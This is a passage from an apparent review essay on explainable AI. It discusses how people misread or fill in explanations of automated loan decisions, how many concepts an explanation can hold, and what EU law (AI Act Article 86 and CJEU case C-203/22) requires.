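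Jacovi and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than an experiment, so they don't show how often people make these mistakes. They count an explanation as successful if the reader's resulting beliefs survive further observations of the system. They don't require it to be faithful, because nobody can fully verify an explanation of a large network. But a false belief can survive for a long time if the reader sees few cases, and most applicants see only one. Jacovi and colleagues propose letting people question the system and try out alternatives, which would give an applicant more chances to find out that she is wrong.

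### Combining an explanation with what people already know

Readers' own knowledge can also stop them from drawing a conclusion that follows from what they are told. Psychologists have studied this with simple statements since the 1980s. When people are told that a lightning storm meant a forest fire and that there was a lightning storm, most infer that there was a fire. Far fewer do so if they also hear that a fire depends on dry leaves, because they can now imagine a storm without a fire. People are also less likely to infer that there was a fire when they think of the extra condition themselves.

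An applicant who hears "With a steady job, we would have approved you" may remember that lenders dislike debt and conclude that a job wouldn't be enough. With the first lender, she would be wrong, so its explanation should include the words "despite your debt" to rule out the condition she is most likely to think of.

A true explanation can also mislead users by making them discount other causes they know about. If people find their lawn wet and learn that it rained, they tend to give the sprinkler less credit, although both may have wet the lawn. The first lender's applicant had a low income and a high debt, which together were enough for a refusal. If the lender mentions only one of these, the applicant may infer that the other didn't matter. This is another reason for the lender to name both.

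Experts can also read explanations hastily. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists tools for inspecting a model of people's incomes, and found that the tools seemed to encourage quick judgements based on a plausible story. Asking people to explain a decision back can expose such judgements, but it does not fully solve the problem. In 2021 Cadario and colleagues found that trying to explain how a doctor detects skin cancer made people more realistic about how well they understood it, but trying to explain how an AI system does it had a smaller effect.

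### How many concepts people can use

A designer needs to know how many concepts an explanation can contain before people stop following it. None of these studies answers that directly, because none increased the number of concepts step by step while measuring how well people could predict or act.

People's preferences are not much help in deciding how many causes to include, because they vary between studies. In Lombrozo's 2007 experiments, people preferred to explain two symptoms with one disease rather than two. But in 2017 Zemla and colleagues found that people preferred several causes to one for everyday questions, such as why China's population was still growing, even when some of the causes were false. Raters in the driving study also gave higher scores to explanations that were longer or mentioned more causes. A designer who follows such ratings may keep adding causes without making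 the explanation more useful.

A 22-person survey by Zečević and colleagues offers a little evidence that people disagree more about causal models with more variables, though the researchers note that tiredness and fading attention may have contributed. The causal graphs that participants had in mind for four everyday examples still fell into a few groups, which suggests that people share many causal beliefs.

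Some people in the survey also described a loop, in which treatment speeds recovery and recovery then reduces the need for treatment. The causal graphs in that method can't contain loops, so an explanation based on such a graph would leave out part of what these people believe. They might reject the explanation or add the missing arrow themselves.

People can come up with several relevant concepts unprompted. The students who listed concepts for the two Sokoban games named at least four or five each on average. But listing concepts is easier than working out how they combine.

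How the concepts combine may matter more than how many there are. The first lender's three facts allow eight different forms, but "two marks against you are enough for a refusal" covers them all. Nine facts would allow 512 forms, and "five marks against you are enough" would still be a short rule. Three facts that combined irregularly could be harder to remember than those nine. A system can also have a vocabulary of hundreds of concepts, as long as each explanation uses only a few.

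Designers currently use their own judgement to decide how many concepts an explanation should include. Madumal and colleagues, for example, keep the first and last links of a causal chain and leave out the middle to avoid overwhelming people. This is a sensible starting point, but readers may fill in the missing links wrongly. To find the limit for a particular group of users, a tester could give some of them two concepts, others four and others eight, and see where their predictions stop improving.

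### What the law requires

European law requires explanations that people can understand, but sets no test of whether they do. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this article from 2 August 2026, though later amendments may have changed the date. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, which arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people subject to such decisions are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It added that telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. This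 resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the court left open whether to imagine a change only in the data or in the person's life. If the first lender considered only single changes to the entries on the form, it could truthfully tell the applicant that none of them would have got her the loan, and she would not learn that a steady job would have.
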